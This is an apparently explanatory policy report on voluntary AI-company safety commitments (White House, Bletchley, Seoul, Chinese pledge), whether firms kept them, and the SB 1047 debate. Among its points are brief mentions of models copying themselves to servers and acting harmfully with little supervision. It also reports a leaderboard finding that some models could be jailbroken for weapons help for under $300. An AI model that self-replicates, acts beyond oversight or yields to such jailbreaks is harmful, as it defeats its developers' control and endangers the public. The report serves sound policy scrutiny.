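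Both versions exclude a model that is weaker than both its developer's best model and the best on the market, however dangerous it is. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and published a report on it, although the July commitments required neither, because the stronger Fable 5 was already on sale.

The July commitments bind companies least when their models are closely matched. If two companies finish similar models in the same month, the commitments may cover the first one released but not the second, because the first has raised the frontier. The companies also never agreed on how to measure "overall more powerful". If a model were the best in the world at finding software flaws but ordinary at everything else, its developer would decide whether it qualified.

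It is unclear whether the September scope replaced the July one for the first seven companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House modified the scope. But the September text does not mention the earlier signatories, and OpenAI published the July wording as its own list of commitments.

### Softer wording in the second round

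The September text has further qualifications. Companies give attention to the five areas of danger "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they red-team in ways consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. A new sentence states that companies at different stages of AI development have different responsibilities.

Some of this makes sense. Adobe would learn little from testing an image generator for help with nerve agents, and Wang and colleagues think some of the original commitments suited certain signatories poorly. For example, a company that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights of its own to protect. But the mention of contracts lets a company create its own reason to test less, by agreeing with a customer or supplier to limit what testers may see.

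The fact sheet for this round repeated the promise to test before release. In it, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

Apple signed on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). That brought the total to 16 companies.

### What the companies did not promise

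The White House commitments set no pass mark for safety tests, and no company promised to withhold a model. If tests showed that a model could give real help with a chemical weapon, its developer could still release the model without breaking a promise, whether it reported the result or left it out on the grounds that publishing it would be irresponsible.

There were practical reasons to leave a pass mark out of the 2023 commitments. Their text describes safety evaluation and red-teaming as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than limiting their legal risk. A company that has to meet a fixed legal test may design its work around that test. But these reasons don't explain why the government created no way to check whether the companies had done any testing.

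The White House created no body to monitor the promises and no penalty for breaking them. Tim Fist, one of the think tank's commentators, wanted a way for companies to prove that they had done enough, particularly on security, where a measure that exists on paper may be far weaker than an effective one.

Two years later, Wang and colleagues tried to score the companies, but the commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had fulfilled them. The researchers therefore split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in the companies' public documents. Apart from the reports promised in the sixth commitment, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence, so a company could in principle keep a promise without anyone outside knowing. The researchers suggest that future signatories publish an account of what they did for each commitment, for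 example six months after signing.

Another gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In the fact sheet, the companies agree that it is vital to release weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks. Paul Scharre called this "a gaping hole in the voluntary commitments". After Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model that month, an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Developers who test such a model's safeguards before release therefore learn little about the versions that other people will make.

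### How long the promises last

The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. They set no other end date, and people could disagree about what this wording means.

The publication duties in California's SB 53 overlap a good deal with the sixth commitment, the promise to report. They have little to do with watermarks, bias or research on climate change, which other commitments cover. One could argue that SB 53 has replaced only the promise to report, or that the commitments are a single package and no law yet covers enough of it to replace any of them. The commitments don't specify whether a state or foreign law counts as a replacement, or who decides.

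Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments remained in place after President Biden's successor repealed his 2023 executive order on AI.

The clause matters to the dispute over a legal duty because it shows that the companies expected one. The text describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and its introduction calls them only a first step towards "binding obligations". Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said they would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to the discussion of new laws. Signing did not commit the companies to any particular bill, but it makes it hard for them to argue that the promises were never meant to become law.

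### Bletchley: governments as testers

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, leaders from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union met nine AI companies. These were the seven July signatories, the French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

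The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the agreement that developers are responsible for devising and conducting safety tests, and that governments have a growing role in ensuring that external evaluations take place before and after release. Governments also plan to build their own capacity to test and to share results with one another. The British government launched UK AISI, originally named the AI Safety Institute, to begin this work.

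This went beyond the White House text, under which the companies chose their own outside experts. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that companies should not "mark their own homework". According to Reuters, he called the result a "landmark agreement".

The statement is much more cautious. In it, the participants "recognised" and "acknowledged" various points and "expressed the shared ambition" to work together. It does not commit any company to handing over a particular model, giving testers a minimum amount of time or waiting for their findings. Politico reported the following April that three of four major developers had yet to provide the early access they had agreed to at the summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

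Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company backed the statement. China had supported a more general declaration on AI risks the day before, but the hosts did not include its representatives in the second day of talks.

### Seoul: limits that the companies set themselves

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the start of a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. They reaffirmed almost the whole White House list as existing good practice and then went further. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains these additions:

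- The companies assess risks throughout a model's life, "including before deploying that model or system". This settles the question of timing that the first White House commitment left open.
- They set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless they reduced them, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give examples.
- They decide in advance what to do when a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy it at all if they cannot bring the risk back below the limit.
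- They publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025.

The Seoul text also covers more models than the White House's July text, since it includes those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. In the earlier example, a new model that scored 100 would now be covered, though the smaller company's model, at 80, still would not.

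The promise not to deploy is the closest any of these texts comes to a pass mark, but each company sets its own. The company takes advice from its government and others "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Two companies could therefore find the same ability in their models and only one would have to stop. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Because outsiders often can't compare or audit the results, a company can defend a fast release while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its competitors.

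External testing also remains partly optional. The companies endorse external red-teaming as good practice, but they agree only to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing their models' risks.

In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation" and showed that the major companies agreed on basic standards.

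Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, which made 20 signatories.

### Who signed what

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, published by the China AI Industry Alliance (2024). They promised to have experts test their models "prior to their release or update". This is clearer about timing than the first White House commitment, and it covers updates, which the White House text does not mention. But the tests focus on general reasoning and on reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and the pledge has no list of catastrophic dangers like the one in the White House text.

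The table shows which companies signed each of the four documents. Dates are those of signature.

| Company | White House | Bletchley testing statement | Seoul | Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | July 2023 | Nov 2023 | May 2024 | No |
| Cohere, IBM | Sept 2023 | No | May 2024 | No |
| Nvidia | Sept 2023 | No | Feb 2025 | No |
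| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Sept 2023 | No | No | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | No | No |
| Mistral, xAI | No | Nov 2023 | May 2024 | No |
| G42, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | No | No | May 2024 | No |
| Magic | No | No | Feb 2025 | No |
| Zhipu | No | No | May 2024 | Dec 2024 |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | No | No | Feb 2025 | Dec 2024 |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and nine others | No | No | No | Dec 2024 |

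xAI is the most important American developer that never joined the White House commitments, though it signed at Bletchley and Seoul. Its business now belongs to SpaceX, the only one of the six companies in the September 2026 accord that is not on the White House's earlier list. In July 2023 Fist could reasonably say that the seven signatories included most of the organisations able to build a frontier model, but that is no longer true.

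DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing from every international list. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers of the Seoul summit approached Chinese companies beforehand, but only Zhipu signed at the time. Singer finds the domestic pledge strikingly similar to the Seoul text, with the important difference that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and on what a company does when a model crosses one. He suggests that Beijing may have considered red lines too restrictive when it wanted AI to help the economy. Moonshot, another Chinese developer of advanced models, was not among the first signatories of any of the four documents.

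The Chinese pledge may still matter more than its voluntary status suggests. The alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and Singer notes that recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms.

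## Have the companies kept those promises?

No government body checks whether the companies keep their promises, so the evidence comes from academics, journalists, campaigners and the companies' own documents. It suggests that the leading developers test their main models before release, but several have published the results late or in little detail. There is much less evidence that the other signatories test for catastrophic dangers.

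### The study of the 16 signatories

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They asked 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, about each of the 16 companies, for a total of 480 answers. Two of the researchers answered every question separately, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 answers, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people answering by coin flip would agree about half the time, so many of the questions must have been close calls. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in the companies' documents.

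The study used only what the companies themselves had published, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Evidence collection ended on 31 December 2024. For questions about a particular model, the study used the company's flagship.

No company met all 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 (83.3%) and Apple last with four (13.3%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. All scores here come from the preprint. The average was 53.3% in the preprint and 52% in the abstract of the version by Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings in October 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from Palantir's score, which the preprint gives as 36.7% in the text and 47% in a table.

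Only ten of the 30 indicators concern red-teaming or public reporting. The table shows how some of the larger companies did on those ten.

| Company | Red-teaming (out of 3) | Public reporting (out of 7) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 5 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 7 | 80.0% |
| Google | 2 | 6 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 5 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 1 | 6 | 66.7% |
| Meta | 2 | 5 | 66.7% |
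| Nvidia | 2 | 6 | 50.0% |
| Apple | 0 | 1 | 13.3% |

Nvidia did as well as OpenAI on testing and reporting alone, although its overall score was far lower. Much of the overall score has nothing to do with testing. For example, the researchers gave full marks for watermarking to companies that make no sound or images, including Anthropic, which got four of its 24 points this way.

The three red-teaming indicators measure whether a company's own staff attack its models, whether outsiders do, and whether the work covers all the dangers named in the commitment. Seven companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming, and eight had published evidence of external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the named dangers. Amazon described several rounds of red-teaming, but the researchers found no sign that it had tested for self-replication or for what its models could do with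 other tools.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Five reported safety evaluations (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and five reported the results of adversarial testing (Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI). Only Anthropic and OpenAI did both. Amazon, for instance, said it had done adversarial testing on its Nova models but did not publish the results.

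### What the scores can show

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company did nothing. Adobe says it red-teams its image generator, Firefly, but it scored zero for internal red-teaming because it did not make clear which risks the testing covers. Only seven of the indicators come under the sixth commitment, the promise to report. On the other 23, a company could keep its promise in full and still score zero. Some companies had reasons not to publish more, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief.

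The scores can also overstate how well a company has kept its promises. The researchers accepted companies' descriptions of their own work and gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was also doing something that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

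The study also can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Having longer to comply probably doesn't explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores partly reflect testing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have done anyway. That would support the argument that a legal duty would put little burden on such companies, but it would be poor evidence that pledges work.

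The study also records whether a report existed by the end of 2024, but not how long after the release it appeared. Lateness became the main complaint in 2025.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, had reached a similar view by talking to people who follow the companies. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Several companies paid outsiders who found flaws, as promised, but excluded jailbreaks. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention by name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. That is a reasonable but partial substitute, because a model could be poor at hacking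 and still be able to copy itself to a rented server.

### The dispute over early access in Britain

Rishi Sunak announced in November 2023 that the new British institute would test AI models before their release, but UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement with the companies was binding. In February 2024 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which summarised a Financial Times report. The institute already had access to at least one unreleased model, Google's Gemini Ultra.

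Politico reported in April 2024 that three of four major developers had not provided early access. The next month, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, which asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report its reasons. The committee described a refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement, but it had not established that any developer had refused. It was responding to "suggestions" that it said would undermine the institute's mission "if true", Computer Weekly reported.

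Prime Minister Sunak told the public that developers had agreed to submit their new models, and the committee's chair, Greg Clark, took the same view. A developer that withheld one would have broken the promise as they understood it, but would not have gone against the more cautious published statement.

The law firm Wiggin reports that the government was still working on access agreements with developers when it replied to the committee. Access has improved since. The minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, always by voluntary agreement (Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary questions, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI gave British testers deep access to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that year, including helpful-only versions.

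However, companies still choose who gets access. According to Captain Compliance, Politico reported in 2026 that European officials were growing frustrated with Anthropic over access to Claude Mythos and how open the company was about it.

### The late reports of 2025

In the first seven months of 2025, three large developers released important models or tools without a safety report.

| Release | Developer | Date | Safety report |
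|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | February 2025 | 22 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | Short version 22 days later, details after 34 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | No separate report |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | Dated 42 days later |

Google's case attracted the most criticism. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, write that the company said Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals by "meaningful margins", so the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model. They add that Google had made similar reporting promises at Seoul and under a code of conduct drawn up by the G7 group of rich democracies.

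Google's explanation was that the release was "experimental". Its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said the company had already run safety tests and would publish them when the model went into full production. But Google had already released the model in any ordinary sense of the word. Days earlier, it had offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, as TIME reported.

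Google's first report, in mid-April, had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results and concluded that the model was significantly more capable in hacking and some other areas but not yet dangerous. It mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish its reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose which outside bodies tested each model and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by UK AISI. It then told TIME that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release. It also named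 Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

Google's report was 34 days late by the industry's usual standard, but it still satisfies the White House commitments, which set no deadline. Google has a weaker case under the Seoul commitments, because it promised to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments and took five months to answer the question about UK AISI. Nobody has produced evidence that Google broke the central promise, to test before release, but for a month users had to take its word that the tests had happened and that the results were acceptable.

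OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4.1 without a safety report is easier to defend. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reports that a company spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and would have no separate system card. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many tests. That put GPT-4.1 outside both versions of the White House commitments, so OpenAI had not promised a report on it. OpenAI had promised reports on major advances, and Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks on the web, fits that description better. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously before release.

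xAI went further than either. It launched Grok 4 in an hour-long presentation on 9 July, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), and published no safety results. A week later the company did not answer questions about whether a report existed. Its adviser Dan Hendrycks said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, without giving results, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

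xAI did later publish a report, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, although TIME was still reporting on 29 August that none existed. At Seoul, xAI had agreed to be open about its risk assessments.

Meta published a report with its Llama 4 model in 2025, but researchers criticised it as too short. Hersey (2025) reports in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, an overview from that September, that campaigners worried Google had found a new way to avoid its commitments when releasing models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies.

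### How long the tests took

A company can publish its safety report on time even if it rushed the testing. According to a Washington Post article cited by Transformer, OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week in 2024. An OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

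This is one insider's account, and a large team might do more in a week than a small one does in a month. The claim about the party is more telling, because it suggests that managers had fixed the date before they saw the results. SecureBio had four business days with a later OpenAI model, which also suggests that the date was fixed in advance. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its test results, so its launch dates are not always final.

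None of this broke a promise, since the commitments set no minimum, and a law that only copied them would set none either.

### Has the gap closed?

The newest broad comparison of company practice is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine developers from public documents and a survey, up to 3 June, and sorted it into 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. This approach relies much more on opinion than the yes-or-no method of Wang and colleagues, but it can consider how good a company's tests are.

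Anthropic scored highest, with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. Their scores on the American four-point scale were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute gave the companies the following grades in the three of its six areas that bear most directly on testing.

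| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F | F | D- |

The gap between the leading companies and the rest has not closed, and it has probably grown. In the Future of Life Institute's first index, in 2024, Anthropic had a C and the other five companies D+ or lower, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since moved up to join Anthropic. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of its winter 2025 edition, reported that the top performers were widening their lead. The list of companies has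 changed between editions, so small differences in grade mean little, but these three developers are still well ahead.

Meta is the main exception. It failed in 2024 but rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest edition. It has published a fuller safety framework and now pays outsiders to look for flaws related to catastrophic risks.

xAI fell from fourth to seventh even though it now publishes much more than it did for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) appeared in August, after the index, and the company corrected several results five days later. The reviewers' objection was to the substance. They found no data on whether xAI's models could carry out AI research, and no procedure linking a dangerous result to the decision to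 release.

Some of the low grades may be due to companies not answering the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, which came last, said the index did not suit its approach of releasing open-weight models. This is a fair point about some safeguards, since users can remove them. It is a weaker defence of an F in risk assessment, because a developer can test an open model for dangerous abilities before release as easily as a closed one. The developer also has more reason to test an open model, since it can't take the model back.

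The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model comes close to a danger limit, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text permits such changes if the company publishes its reasons, so a company can keep to the commitments while promising less than it did in 2024. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

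A company's good marks for its safety process don't guarantee that its models are well protected. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Google had the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI that month.

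Two more scorecards appeared in early December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. The tracker described in Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) measures how models behave when they work on their own. Results differed widely between models, and open-weight models did worst. Both scorecards rate the finished model, so a poor result could mean that the developer never ran the relevant test, or that it ran it, saw the problem and released the model anyway.

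## Would a legal duty only formalise what firms say they do?

The claim that a legal duty would only formalise what firms say they do became famous with California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of the bill two months after the first White House commitments and introduced the full text in February 2024. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, he said he was simply requiring the labs to do the safety testing they had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform".

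The state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had taken much the same view in June. Its analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), calls the bill's requirements "not onerous" and finds the risk assessments broadly in line with "procedures these developers already claim to implement". The word "claim" leaves open whether developers actually follow those procedures.

Wiener was sometimes careful in his wording too. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, written to two investment firms that opposed him, Wiener (2024) said the bill would turn "these and other important safety requirements" into law. How far his claim was true depends on how much of the bill consists of "other" requirements.

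### The bill beside the promises

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of that computation, so the bill would at first have covered no model on the market.

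Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" or materially help someone to cause one. Critical harms included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
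- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human supervision, in ways that would be criminal in a person.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The table compares the bill's main requirements with the companies' earlier promises.

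| SB 1047 | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Already promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for severe dangers before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written safety protocol | Only a report on safety procedures | Yes, a published safety framework | Yes, from May 2024 |
| Ability to shut the model down | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit of the company | No | No | No |
| No release at unreasonable risk | No | Yes, at a limit the company sets | Partly |
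| Penalties and damages | No | No | No |

On testing, Wiener was right about the principle, but the bill added much detail. A developer would have had to test a model before selling it or using it for its own business, and to keep records good enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill also covered any model above the threshold, whereas the White House text covered only models more powerful than any already released.

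The written protocol was new when Wiener introduced the bill, because the Seoul summit was three months away. By the time the legislature voted, 16 companies had promised to publish a safety framework and, under the UK government's text, to adhere to it, but they had not promised to have it ready before training began.

The companies also promised at Seoul to withhold a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves. Under SB 1047 the limit would have been an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and a court could have disagreed with the company about what was unreasonable. A developer could therefore have kept its Seoul promise and still broken the law.

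The other three items were new. The shutdown rule would have required developers to be able to stop the training and use of every copy under their control. Most companies that run a model on their own servers could presumably do this already, but none had promised it. The auditor would have checked the company's compliance and internal controls, whereas the outside red-teaming promised in 2023 has experts test the model itself. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million, before any damages.

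In one respect, SB 1047 demanded less than the companies had promised the White House. They had said they would publish their safety evaluations, but the bill would have required them to publish only edited versions of the protocol and the audit report, not the test results. They would also have had to send the attorney general a signed statement about a model's risks within 30 days of its release.

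So Wiener's claim was accurate for testing and, by August 2024, largely accurate for the protocol. It was inaccurate for the bill as a whole, because audits and liability were new and would have made the other duties enforceable.

### Vague standards

Meta's deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, told Wiener in June that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made the argument more fully. She wrote that no standardised evaluation could yet establish with confidence that a model might cause a critical harm. She objected that the bill still based liability on guidance that the industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had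 not yet written.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the Seoul commitments existed and that NIST had just published detailed draft guidance. He added that legislators who wait for completely clear standards will never legislate. The final bill required developers only to "consider" such guidance. It also replaced an earlier demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care". thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* describes reasonable care as the default standard in common law, which judges develop case by case.

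Courts are familiar with the standard of reasonable care, but it doesn't specify how many people a developer should put in an uplift trial. The bill gave some help by letting courts compare a developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A company that tested as thoroughly as its best competitors would have had a good defence, though not a certain one.

Meta and Lofgren were right that the science of safety testing was immature. But that also weakens the case for relying on voluntary testing, because the companies had used the same immature tests to reassure the public.

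Some complaints about the drafting led to changes. The spring version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities in a model, and to certify the answer under penalty of perjury. Developers that could rule them out were exempt from many of the other duties. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing and removed it.

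### Other people's misuse and open-weight models

Open-weight models raised a harder problem because anyone can remove their safeguards by fine-tuning them, or training them further on new data. SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care over such altered copies. Responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned the model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

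The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety on those terms. It cited a leaked, possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens (word fragments) for GPT-4's training. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning could start to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens, some 65 million times fewer. An attacker could therefore change a model a great deal while staying far below the point where the original developer's responsibility ended.

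Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models in response, which would hurt the smaller companies that build on them. The Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source developers EleutherAI and Hugging Face, asked for responsibility to be "tailored and proportionate".

Lofgren also feared that a compulsory "kill switch" would scare off entrepreneurs, because the developer could turn off the model their product relied on. The bill's text contradicts this part of her objection, because the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. A company that had downloaded an open model could have kept running it.

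On liability, Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary law, whatever the developer's size. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investment firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, answered that contracts between developers and users block many such claims. The bill's duties added to existing law, so they could only have increased a developer's legal exposure. Wiener also told the investors that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. In the final text, the large penalties did require harm or an imminent threat, but a court could order a developer to stop a violation without either.

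Under the bill, an open-weight developer whose model had no catastrophic abilities would have had to assess it, keep records and pay for audits, and could then have published the weights. If the model did have such abilities, and anyone could strip out its safeguards cheaply, the developer might have been unable to publish the weights lawfully. In 2023 the companies had agreed only to consider the security risks before releasing weights. The restriction was therefore more than a formality, though people who think that nobody should publish such a model will see it as the purpose of the bill.

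Some large companies still support the objection. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter that Microsoft organised in July 2026 and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI. The signatories argued that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because attackers can breach or misuse those too.

### Start-ups and the $100 million threshold

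More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains new companies, warning about the bill's "vague language", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Wiener answered that a company had no duties under the bill unless it spent more than $100 million training a model or a large sum fine-tuning one.

Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold largely meaningless because even young AI companies routinely spent more than that on training. It cited the many start-ups that had raised over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But a company can spend that money on several models, salaries and offices, while the bill counted only the computation used for one model.

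The firm had a better point about fine-tuning. When it wrote its letter, the bill set a threshold for fine-tuning in computing operations but not in dollars, and the legislature added the $10 million minimum later. The firm also wrongly thought that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law. The duties applied to "developers", and a start-up that made small changes to another company's model did not meet that definition.

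The firm also worried about growth in training computation, which was increasing 4.1-fold a year by the figures it cited. At that rate, successors to the leading models of mid-2024 would have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations within about 20 months. More companies would have been covered later, but only if they spent $100 million on a single model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the dollar threshold.

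Democrats on the House Science Committee were worried for the opposite reason. They wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulators and protect their dominance. Large companies do sometimes benefit from rules this way. The bill's safeguard was a nine-member board with one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. No board member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

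A legal duty could still affect small companies indirectly. Andrew Ng told KQED that the threat of legal action would discourage large companies from sharing open software with small ones. The cost threshold does not prevent this, because a start-up that is exempt from the law can still lose access to a model whose developer is covered by it.

### State or federal rules

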